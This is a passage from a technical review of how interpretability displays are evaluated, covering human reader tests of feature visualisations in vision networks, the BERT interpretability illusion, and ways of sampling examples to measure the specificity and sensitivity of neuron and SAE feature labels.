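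Ten of the 23 participants were experts. Borowski and colleagues expected them to do better than the others but found no significant difference (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts. It is also unclear how the experts' knowledge could have helped. The researchers told lay participants only that a computer program had "favourite" images and asked them to find another one. This requires seeing what several pictures have in common, which people can do without having studied neural networks.

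Participants disagreed about whether the synthetic images made sense. Their ratings of how intuitive the images were, on a scale from −100 to +100, averaged close to neutral, and a few people found the images exhausting to interpret. When the researchers looked through the questions afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they couldn't explain how participants had done it.

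### Hand-picked and random channels

The first experiment also tested the effect of curation. The experimenters drew 36 of the 45 channels at random. The other nine were hand-picked because they looked interpretable. Seven of these came from a selection in *Feature Visualization*, and the experimenters picked the other two. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels. The difference was significant when photographs and synthetic images were analysed together (p = 0.035), but not for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18) separately. Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small.

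This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of curated displays, but a "small" difference could still be several percentage points. Ten people judging nine hand-picked channels gave 90 answers for each type of image, compared with 360 for the random channels. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points for synthetic images. For photographs, the overall score was already 92%, which left little room for improvement. All nine hand-picked channels also came from the same one of the four branches in each block of the network, so the comparison partly reflects differences between branches.

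The experiment also covers only one kind of curation, the choice of channels. A researcher could also mislead readers by looking through many images of a single unit and publishing the most suggestive ones. This test wouldn't detect that, because the same procedure produced the images for every channel.

### Covering part of a photograph

Comments on this work led the group to a second task. Supporters of feature visualisation had argued that a synthetic image isolates what causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs mix the cause with whatever accompanies it. For example, a channel that detects dogs' eyes will have whole dogs' faces among its top photographs. If synthetic images isolate the cause, people who have seen them should be better than people who have seen photographs at predicting how the unit's activation changes when part of a picture is covered.

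In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excite a channel and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. They made two versions of each photograph, placing the square where it lowered the activation most in one and least in the other. Readers had to say which version excited the channel more. The readers were 323 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, plus the two first authors. Each crowdworker saw only one type of display.

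| Display | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

Every display helped a little, but the synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. The g for synthetic images was only 20%, compared with about 64% in the first experiment. The two authors, who had designed the task and certainly paid attention, did one to six points better than the crowdworkers.

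Readers could do well above chance here without learning anything about the channel. The researchers tested simple rules, such as always choosing the version in which the main object stays visible, or the one in which the square covers a plainer area. Each rule was right about 63% of the time, only four or five points below readers who had seen the synthetic images.

Some of the questions may have been unreasonably hard. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could miss part of what mattered, and people did better when the channel's activation differed more between the two versions. Even so, the same kind of display was quite good for recognising another strongly activating photograph but poor for identifying which part of a photograph the channel responds to. This is a difficulty for the simplest form of the third view, because whether readers can use a display correctly depends on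 what they are using it for.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, dates from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave more than 1,900 crowdworkers the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. Scale could plausibly have made units easier to interpret, because networks with more training data tend to make decisions more like people's, and bigger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit.

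Readers shown photographs scored about 80% for all nine networks, and none of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs again beat synthetic images wherever the researchers compared the two. The advantage of photographs is the best-supported finding in this line of work, since the group had also reproduced it with crowdworkers in 2021.

In the same study, scores depended heavily on the choice of questions. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same displays but asked about less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even for photographs at the 99th percentile, which still excite a unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. With synthetic images, readers scored close to chance on a slightly harder test. The units that were easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

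Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel consider the harder questions fair because each unit's activations form a smooth distribution with a single peak, so moderate and extreme activations should reflect the same behaviour. This doesn't quite follow, because a unit could respond strongly to cats and moderately to cars and still have a smooth, single-peaked distribution. If the harder questions are unfair, the problem is the display, which would show only the cats.

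A reader can score well on the easy two-photograph test while having the wrong label for a neuron. One of the curve detectors described earlier could be mistaken for a clock detector from its top photographs. A reader who made that mistake would still correctly pick a new clock over a photograph that suppresses the neuron, and would start to answer wrongly only when the questions included curves without clocks.

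### A program in place of readers

Testing every display on people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used about 30 readers per unit, which is enough to compare networks but leaves a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points on a single unit that scores 80%. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 12 million live features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would cost about $43 million.

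Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the reader with a program. It uses an existing measure of how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the images in the display that excite and suppress the unit, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs, and s(q, E) the average similarity between q and the images in E. The program's probability of answering correctly is

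$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 questions. The researchers fitted α to people's answers on 5% of the units and had nothing else to adjust.

The program's scores correlated with readers' scores at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole networks. Because the readers' scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82 for units. The researchers then used the program to select untested units from two networks, taking the 42 predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each, and tested them with 236 new participants. The average predicted scores were 99% for the easiest units and about 60% for the hardest, and the participants' scores were close to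 both.

This is also better evidence about curation than the nine hand-picked channels. Selecting units with an effective measure can raise readers' scores from near chance to near perfect within the same network. Borowski and colleagues found that curation had a small effect, but that may be because the people who picked those channels judged by eye, or because almost every channel was easy at the extremes. Anyone who reports a high reader score should therefore also report how they chose the units.

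With the program, the researchers could compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 80% to 91%, with GoogLeNet highest, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. In an exploratory comparison, SAE features did no better than the units of the original layer. This is hard to reconcile with Jermyn's ratings, which strongly favoured features over neurons. The difference may arise because Jermyn worked with text, or because he looked at the whole range of activations. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if judged by its strongest activations alone.

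### Right answers without understanding

The program's success suggests that the two-photograph test is easier than it looks. The program measures which photograph looks more like which set of pictures, without identifying what a unit detects. Its measurements predict how well people will do on a unit almost as accurately as the data allow. People may reach their answers in a different way, but the test gives them little reason to do more than match pictures.

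Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the test for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the images that excite the unit most with images from the middle of its range. They kept the suppressing images. If readers needed to know what excites the unit, their scores should have fallen to 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the suppressing images. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had described the same strategy.

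Colin and colleagues argue that this undermines comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is further above its new baseline, by about 27 points against 23. Subtracting the baseline therefore reverses the ranking, but dividing that gain by the available improvement, as in the formula for g, puts both networks at about 57%. The safer conclusion is that the original difference meant little. Ruling things out is also partly legitimate, since knowing what suppresses a unit is knowledge about the unit, though it isn't part of what a label such as "dog detector" means.

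Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that have no wrong photograph to rule out. Both test how well readers understand SAE features in six vision networks. The display combines a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps that show where the feature is active. In one task, readers see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people.

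To score a click, they take the value of the heat map at that point and work out the share p of pixels that are no brighter. If p_μ is the same share for the map's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2\,p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2\,(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a click on a point of average brightness scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues treat this as chance, but a person who clicked at random would average 0.75 − p_μ/2. That equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below average. In a map with one small bright spot, perhaps 80% of them are, and random clicks would average 0.35. Focused features are therefore harder to hit by luck, so the flaw can't explain the finding that readers do better on networks whose features are more focused.

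The network trained on labelled images scored 86 out of 100 in the clicking task, while four widely used general-purpose networks of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. The new tasks also have weaknesses, because they check people's answers against machine output. A click counts as correct only if it matches a heat map, and a description only if an image-and-text model rates it as fitting. The order of the networks stayed broadly the same when the researchers scored the clicks with a different kind of map.

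Readers' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which came last in the clicking task and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only measure how clear people find a display. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images of 100 random SAE features without knowing which method had produced them. The paper's own method got the best ratings, and blinding rules out favouritism, but a clear image can still be misleading.

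A reader who can predict a unit's behaviour perfectly may still learn little about the network. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class, and these networks performed about as well as those trained without the penalty, or better. Selective neurons are the easiest for readers to describe, so in those networks, at least, a reader could have made correct predictions from the clearest displays and learned about something the network's performance did not depend on.

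### Few tests for language models

All of these experiments concern images. Reader tests are hard to find for the dashboards that show researchers text excerpts and promoted tokens for features in language models. Most evaluation of these features is automated. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant systems, from OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI, which both produce autointerpretability scores. Jermyn's blinded scoring comes closest to a reader test, but he rated how well his interpretation fitted the excerpts he saw and did not have to predict new ones.

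The test would be easy to adapt. A reader could study a feature's page and then pick which of two new excerpts activates the feature. The results on images suggest some precautions. Some readers should answer without seeing the page, because one excerpt may simply look more remarkable. The activating excerpts should come from the whole range of activations, in proportion to how common they are. The other excerpts should include near misses, such as text about Oklahoma law for a feature labelled "Texas law", so that matching the general topic isn't enough.

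It would also be better to ask about many features than to ask many people about a few. If true accuracy varies between features with variance v_f, and single answers vary around it with variance v_a, then U features with R answers each give an average with variance

$$\frac{v_f}{U} + \frac{v_a}{U R}$$

For a fixed total number of answers UR, the second term stays constant and the first shrinks as U grows. Colin and colleagues found the same in a pilot study and designed their study accordingly. But with one or two answers per feature, a researcher learns how good the dashboards are on average and almost nothing about any one of them, so the result can't justify publishing a particular display.

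### Crowdworkers and researchers

Researchers are the main readers of these displays, but crowdworkers are much cheaper and easier to find. The 2020 study found no difference between experts and lay people, so crowdworkers seemed to be acceptable substitutes. However, their responses need careful filtering. In the 2023 study, about 57,000 of more than 130,000 responses failed the quality checks, though more than 10,000 of those failed only because the person had already taken part.

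A larger problem is that the experiments give everyone the same brief task. A researcher who studies a unit can look at weak activations, follow connections to other layers, draw new test images and change the label when something doesn't fit. Researchers studying InceptionV1 relabelled a supposed detector of upward-facing curves in this way. Experts should have an advantage in that kind of work, but choosing between two extreme photographs can't reveal it. Crowdworkers are good stand-ins for a reader who glances at a figure in a paper, but the experiments are weak evidence of what a specialist can learn from the same material in a week.

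### Displays tuned to the test

If researchers choose the display with the highest score, that score will overstate the display's accuracy. Suppose ten displays of a unit each have a true accuracy of 80%, and 30 readers test each one. The highest score will be about 90% by luck alone. A second test with new readers and new photographs would reveal this, but only if the researchers had not used those photographs to design the display.

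Testing a display on new readers can't correct a weakness in the task itself. If a program chose nine photographs to raise scores in the two-photograph test, it would tend to choose ones that look alike, because the next extreme photograph will probably look like them too. Including the unit's weaker or unrelated responses wouldn't help raise the score, but readers need to see them to judge the unit's specificity. The most misleading display of a polysemantic unit could therefore get the highest score.

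Researchers can also optimise the network itself for a high score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes using automatic measures of properties such as clarity, checked against people's judgements, to improve a model's interpretability as well as rate it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel likewise hope that researchers will train networks to score well, and write that "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". When they tracked the score during an ordinary training run of ResNet-50, it jumped to about 93% after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then declined as the network got better at recognising objects. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A network trained to maximise the score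 might keep the simple detectors.

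## Whether the strongest examples show what a unit responds to

Top-activating examples are usually the easiest display to interpret, but they show only a tiny and unusual part of what a unit does. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's tests, they gave readers little help with photographs that produced less extreme activations. Defenders of these examples reply that a network acts mainly on strong activations, so a display should concentrate on those.

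### A perfect list for a poor label

Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and a researcher has labelled the unit "bridges". Its activations run from 0 to 10, and the table divides that range into three equal intervals.

| Interval | Tokens | Share that fit the label | Tokens that fit | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 500 | 100% | 500 | 8 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 60% | 1,500 | 4 |
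| Weakest | 7,000 | 10% | 700 | 0.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 1.75 |

All of the top 20 tokens are about bridges, so the unit looks perfectly specific, but only 27% of all the tokens it is active on are about bridges. A list of up to 500 tokens would give the same impression. The unit is active on 2,700 tokens about bridges, so if the corpus contains 9,000 such tokens, its sensitivity is 30%. Someone who saw only the top 20 and used this unit to find passages about bridges would not know that about 73% of the tokens it picked out were about something else, or that it missed 70% of the tokens about bridges.

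### One neuron in several collections of text

The strongest examples also depend on which collection of text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

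To find out how often this happens, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They picked random neurons and random directions in activation space, and showed annotators the ten sentences that scored highest on each. They also showed them sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

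| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average seems to depend on a small number of neurons, since each collection contributed only five to eight of the 25 sets.

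The result for random directions is more damaging to top-activating lists than the result for neuron 221. In BERT, almost any direction produces a theme, so a theme in a neuron's top sentences is weaker evidence that the neuron has a special role than a researcher would normally assume. In the search arithmetic, p was the chance that a meaningless unit looks coherent. If random directions count as meaningless, p is about 80% here. They may not be entirely meaningless, because a random direction can partly line up with several real ones, but a researcher can't tell that from the list.

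Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each collection. A simple classifier could distinguish most of the collections using only the activations. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest few in any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. They compared the distances among a set's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference is statistically clear, but it doesn't establish that closeness explains most of the patterns. The third cause is the annotators, who differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns.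 One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25.

A few outlier sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in these lists. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so the outliers can't fully explain it.

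The researchers did find some directions with a stable meaning when they looked at the full range of activations. They split each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four collections. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. Many of the words were ordinary, such as "can" and "is", and are easy to miss in a list of ten sentences.

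Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This advice applies to SAE features too, although the illusion may be rarer for them. BERT's neurons have some activation on every sentence, while an SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, so its strongest examples are less likely to rank highest merely because they lie at the edge of a dataset.

### What weaker activations contain

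Templeton and colleagues measured how specificity changes with activation strength for four SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". For each feature, they took roughly 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the label. They also checked some examples by hand. The texts with the strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened.

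The weaker examples were still related to each feature's main concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to similar bridges, tourist attractions and other San Francisco landmarks. The feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. The model might use a weak activation to represent low confidence, or to mark something related to the central idea. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or overlap between features might cause activations that serve no purpose. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that strong examples don't reveal.

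If weak activations mark related ideas, a label such as "landmarks and bridges, above all the Golden Gate" describes the feature better than "Golden Gate Bridge", but if they come from overlap, the shorter label may be right and the feature noisy. The critic who estimated that the shorter label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations was right to ask for the overall figure, but that figure doesn't show which explanation is correct. A researcher could get some evidence by checking whether the weak examples share a theme of their own.

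Templeton and colleagues defend concentrating on strong activations by saying that very weak ones probably mean little. They observed that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. Rounding also lowers sensitivity. In the invented example, discarding the weakest interval would raise specificity from 27% to 67% but lower sensitivity from 30% to 22%. This may be worthwhile, as long as the researcher states the threshold and reports both figures as measured after rounding.

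Their other argument is that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is true token by token, but weaker activations are so much more common that they can matter more in total. In the example, the strongest 500 tokens supply 23% of the total activation and the middle interval supplies 57%. Let a_i be the activation on token i, and let c_i be 1 if the token fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. A specificity that gives strong activations more weight is

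$$S_r = \frac{\sum_i a_i^{\,r}\, c_i}{\sum_i a_i^{\,r}}$$

With r = 0, every active token counts equally and the figure is 27%. It rises to about 59% with r = 1 and about 76% with r = 2. Setting an SAE feature to zero changes the reconstruction by an amount whose square is proportional to a², which is some reason to use r = 2. But the effect on later layers may not scale this way, so researchers would need to measure it to know which weighting is right. Under all three weightings, the figure in this example is well below the 100% that the top 20 suggest.

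In a steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction is connected with the bridge. But the feature never activates that strongly in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show how much its ordinary activations matter, whether strong or weak.

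*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support for using the strongest activations. It studies concept vectors, which are directions that researchers match to a concept in advance. It reports that activations along these vectors are often noisy and inconsistent, and argues that only those in the high tail of the distribution give a reliable signal. If so, someone who wants to know whether a passage contains a concept should look at the strongest activations. But most activations would then be a poor guide to the concept, as critics of top-activating lists say.

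### Texts that fail to activate a feature

A list of examples that activate a unit, strongly or weakly, can't show which relevant inputs fail to activate it. Templeton and colleagues found this sensitivity difficult to measure because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. This is encouraging, but the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article is about as central an example as one could choose.

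*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a way to test thousands of features without using labels at all. The procedure has four steps:

1. Search two million tokens of text for excerpts that activate the feature. Keep the ten strongest and five more, drawn so that stronger activations have a better chance.
2. Show these 15 excerpts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it to write ten new texts of the same kind.
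3. Run the new texts through the network that the SAE describes.
4. Count the share of them that activate the feature.

The researchers left labels out so that a bad label would not count against a feature. When they added machine-written labels, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Most of these did well. Of the 1,347 with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so a feature that really responds to 70% of such texts would still score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore be more sensitive than their scores indicate. The same feature would score 0.2 or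 lower only about once in 600 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the 23.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples held back for the test. They never rated texts written for a different feature above "weakly related". Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

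About 6% of high-scoring features had poor sensitivity by this measure, but the share across the whole SAE could be higher or lower, because the researchers had to exclude rare features and those that stopped activating on shortened excerpts. These two rules excluded 79% of features in SAEs of this size. The test also tends to overstate the sensitivity of the remaining features, because the language model mostly imitated the strongest examples when it wrote new texts. If a feature labelled "bridges" responds strongly only to famous suspension bridges, the new texts will probably be about famous suspension bridges too. The feature could then get a perfect score without responding to most writing about bridges.

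Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One likely cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates on them instead. A mathematics feature, for example, may fail to activate on algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature. The "Arabic script" feature that did not activate on the prefix "al-" seems to be a similar case. Features in larger SAEs tend to look more interpretable, so a reader who sees only activating examples may notice that improvement but not the drop in sensitivity.

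### Testing a label across all inputs

Most crowdsourced tests of a neuron's label ask people whether it fits the strongest examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, tested labels against the whole range of activations at an affordable price. They measured the correlation between a neuron's activation a_i on each image and the presence c_i of the labelled concept:

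$$\rho = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i, \qquad \bar a_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}, \quad \bar c_i=\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here μ and σ are averages and standard deviations over all N images. The correlation falls if the unit activates on images that don't fit the label or fails to activate on images that do. For a unit that is either on or off and rarely on, with a label that rarely applies, the correlation is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. Treating the "bridges" unit as on or off gives about 0.28. Using its activation strengths gives about 0.4, because the strongest activations fit the label best.

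Calculating ρ exactly requires asking people about every image, which costs around $600 for one label on one neuron with 50,000 images. A random sample is cheaper but often useless, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will include none of them about five times in six.

The researchers' solution was to sample some images more often than others and correct for it afterwards. The estimate is most precise if the chance of drawing an image is proportional to |ā_i c̄_i|, its contribution to the correlation. Nobody knows c_i before asking people, so the researchers used a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. To avoid relying on it completely, they gave 20% of the weight to uniform sampling:

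$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\cdot\frac1N, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{sample}} \frac{1/N}{q(x_i)}\;\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

The fraction in the sum corrects for the uneven sampling. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. This method, model-guided importance sampling, needed about a thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

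Raters' mistakes were the other problem. Crowdworkers judged about 23% of images wrongly. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 images and wrongly mark nearly 11,500. The researchers therefore asked several people about each image and used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior estimate. If 5% of images contain the concept and three raters all say an image does, they have about a 66% chance of being right. If only two of the three say so, the chance that the concept is present is about 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed per image by about a factor of three, and the two methods together reduced the cost by about a factor of 40.

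The main study covered 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with labels from five automated methods. Three people rated each of 180 images for every combination of neuron and method. The labels from the best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations, which Oikarinen and colleagues think is probably why it did best. Another possible reason is that SigLIP helped both to choose its labels and to evaluate them. When the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically clear.

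A correlation of 0.2 may understate the labels' value, because the study allowed only one concept per label and many neurons respond to several. In an automated version of the test, letting Linear Explanations combine concepts raised its average from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 for ViT-B/16. Errors that remain in the ratings also lower the correlation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the strongest examples may describe SAE features better than neurons, because SAE features are less polysemantic. But the low specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests that this needs checking for each feature.

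### Six ways to draw the examples

The same unit can look very different under different sampling rules. The last column applies each rule to the "bridges" unit.

| Rule | Steps | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Rank all inputs by activation and take the first k | 20 of 20 fit the label |
| Equal activation intervals | Divide the range from zero to the maximum into equal intervals, then draw the same number of inputs from each | The fit falls from 100% to 60% to 10%, with a plain average of 57% |
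| Random active inputs | List all inputs on which the unit is active and give each the same chance | About 27% fit, and about one in twenty comes from the strongest interval |
| Importance sampling | Estimate how much each input matters to the measurement, draw inputs in proportion, then correct for the unequal chances | Estimates of specificity and sensitivity, from examples that are not typical |
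| Near-threshold inputs | Take inputs just above and just below the point at which the unit becomes active | Roughly 10% fit just above, to compare with the share just below |
| Near-miss negatives | Find inactive inputs that fit the label or almost fit it | Some of the 6,300 tokens about bridges that the unit missed |

A random sample of active inputs is the simplest way to estimate specificity. If 27 of 100 random tokens fit, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 36%. But the sample contains only about five of the strongest activations, too few to reveal much about them. Bricken and colleagues' equal intervals solve that problem. Researchers can still recover the true figure of 27% by multiplying each interval's result by its share of all activations and adding the products: 5% × 100% + 25% × 60% + 70% × 10% = 27%. With 33 tokens from each interval, this estimate is about as precise as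 one from 100 random tokens, and readers can also see how the fit changes with activation strength.

Templeton and colleagues published feature pages where readers can open a larger random sample of activations as well as the top examples. This is better than a top-20 list alone, but few readers are likely to open the random sample for every feature. A short list of both strong and random examples, labelled as such, would make the problem harder to miss.

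Importance sampling works well for evaluating a label but badly for choosing examples to show readers. It over-represents informative inputs by design, so readers who see the sample without the importance weights will misjudge which inputs are common. The method also needs a rough guess at which inputs fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when no model can supply this guess with little compute, sampling in proportion to the square of the activation still does much better than uniform sampling.

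An SAE feature gives every inactive input a value of zero, so its activations don't show which inputs fell just below the threshold. To identify those inputs, researchers need the encoder's weighted sum, w · h + c, before the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If 10% of inputs just above the threshold fit the feature's label and 9% of those just below it do, knowing which side an input is on barely helps predict whether it fits the label. A sharp change at the threshold would suggest that even the weakest activations carry information.

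Near-miss negatives, inputs that resemble the strongest examples but do not activate the unit, are the most useful inputs for correcting a label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. Three labels fitted this example: an error in Python, a typing error of any kind, and an error in code. The feature also activated on similar mistakes in C and Scheme but not on misspellings in English prose, which ruled out the first two labels. It also activated on division by zero, so "typing errors in code" was too narrow. The researchers concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, but said they had not shown that it responds to all of them. More examples of Python errors would probably not have separated these labels.

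A keyword search can find inputs that match a label like "Golden Gate Bridge", though it will miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it. For more abstract labels, a person or a language model needs to judge the text, and mistakes in those judgements will affect the estimate of sensitivity.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Researchers can also choose a small set of examples that represents all the inputs that activate a unit. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed a method for this in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* They designed it to summarise datasets, but it works equally well on these inputs. It selects "prototypes", which together resemble the data as closely as possible, and then "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

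Let x₁, …, x_n be the activating inputs, S a set of m prototypes chosen from them, and k(x, y) a measure of how similar two inputs are. The method adds prototypes one at a time to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_i\sum_{s\in S} k(x_i,s) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{s,t\in S} k(s,t)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many inputs, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another. To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function

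$$f(x) = \frac1n\sum_i k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{s\in S}k(x,s)$$

which is positive where the prototypes leave something out and negative where they over-represent it. Criticisms are inputs for which f(x) is far from zero in either direction. An additional term keeps them from all being alike.

Suppose that 27% of the "bridges" unit's activations are on bridges, 48% on other landmarks and 25% on ferries, and that k is 1 for two inputs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. A top-20 list contains only bridges, which gives an MMD² of about 0.83. The witness function is −0.73 for bridges, 0.48 for other landmarks and 0.25 for ferries, and its positive values mark the kinds missing from the list. If limited to two prototypes, the method picks a landmark and then a bridge, which lowers the MMD² to about 0.12. The largest remaining gap is 0.25, for ferries, so the first criticism is a ferry. These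 three examples would show a reader that "bridges" is too narrow, but not how common each kind is.

The result depends heavily on the choice of k. If researchers measure similarity by the network's own activations, two inputs can count as alike even if no reader would see a resemblance. If they use a separate model, the examples shown will depend on which inputs that model represents similarly. The method also counts weak activations as heavily as strong ones unless researchers weight them, so the dispute over which activations matter remains. It is also unsuitable for finding rare behaviour. If 0.1% of the activations were on instructions for sabotaging a bridge, the witness function for them would be only 0.001, and the method would choose many ordinary examples first.

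## Whether a synthetic image can stand for a unit

A feature visualisation doesn't depend on inputs that someone has already collected, so it may show a response that no list of top-activating examples would. But optimisation without added constraints produces something close to noise. Researchers adjust a series of settings to get recognisable pictures, often judging the results by eye, and how well a picture describes its unit depends partly on those adjustments.

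### From random noise to a picture

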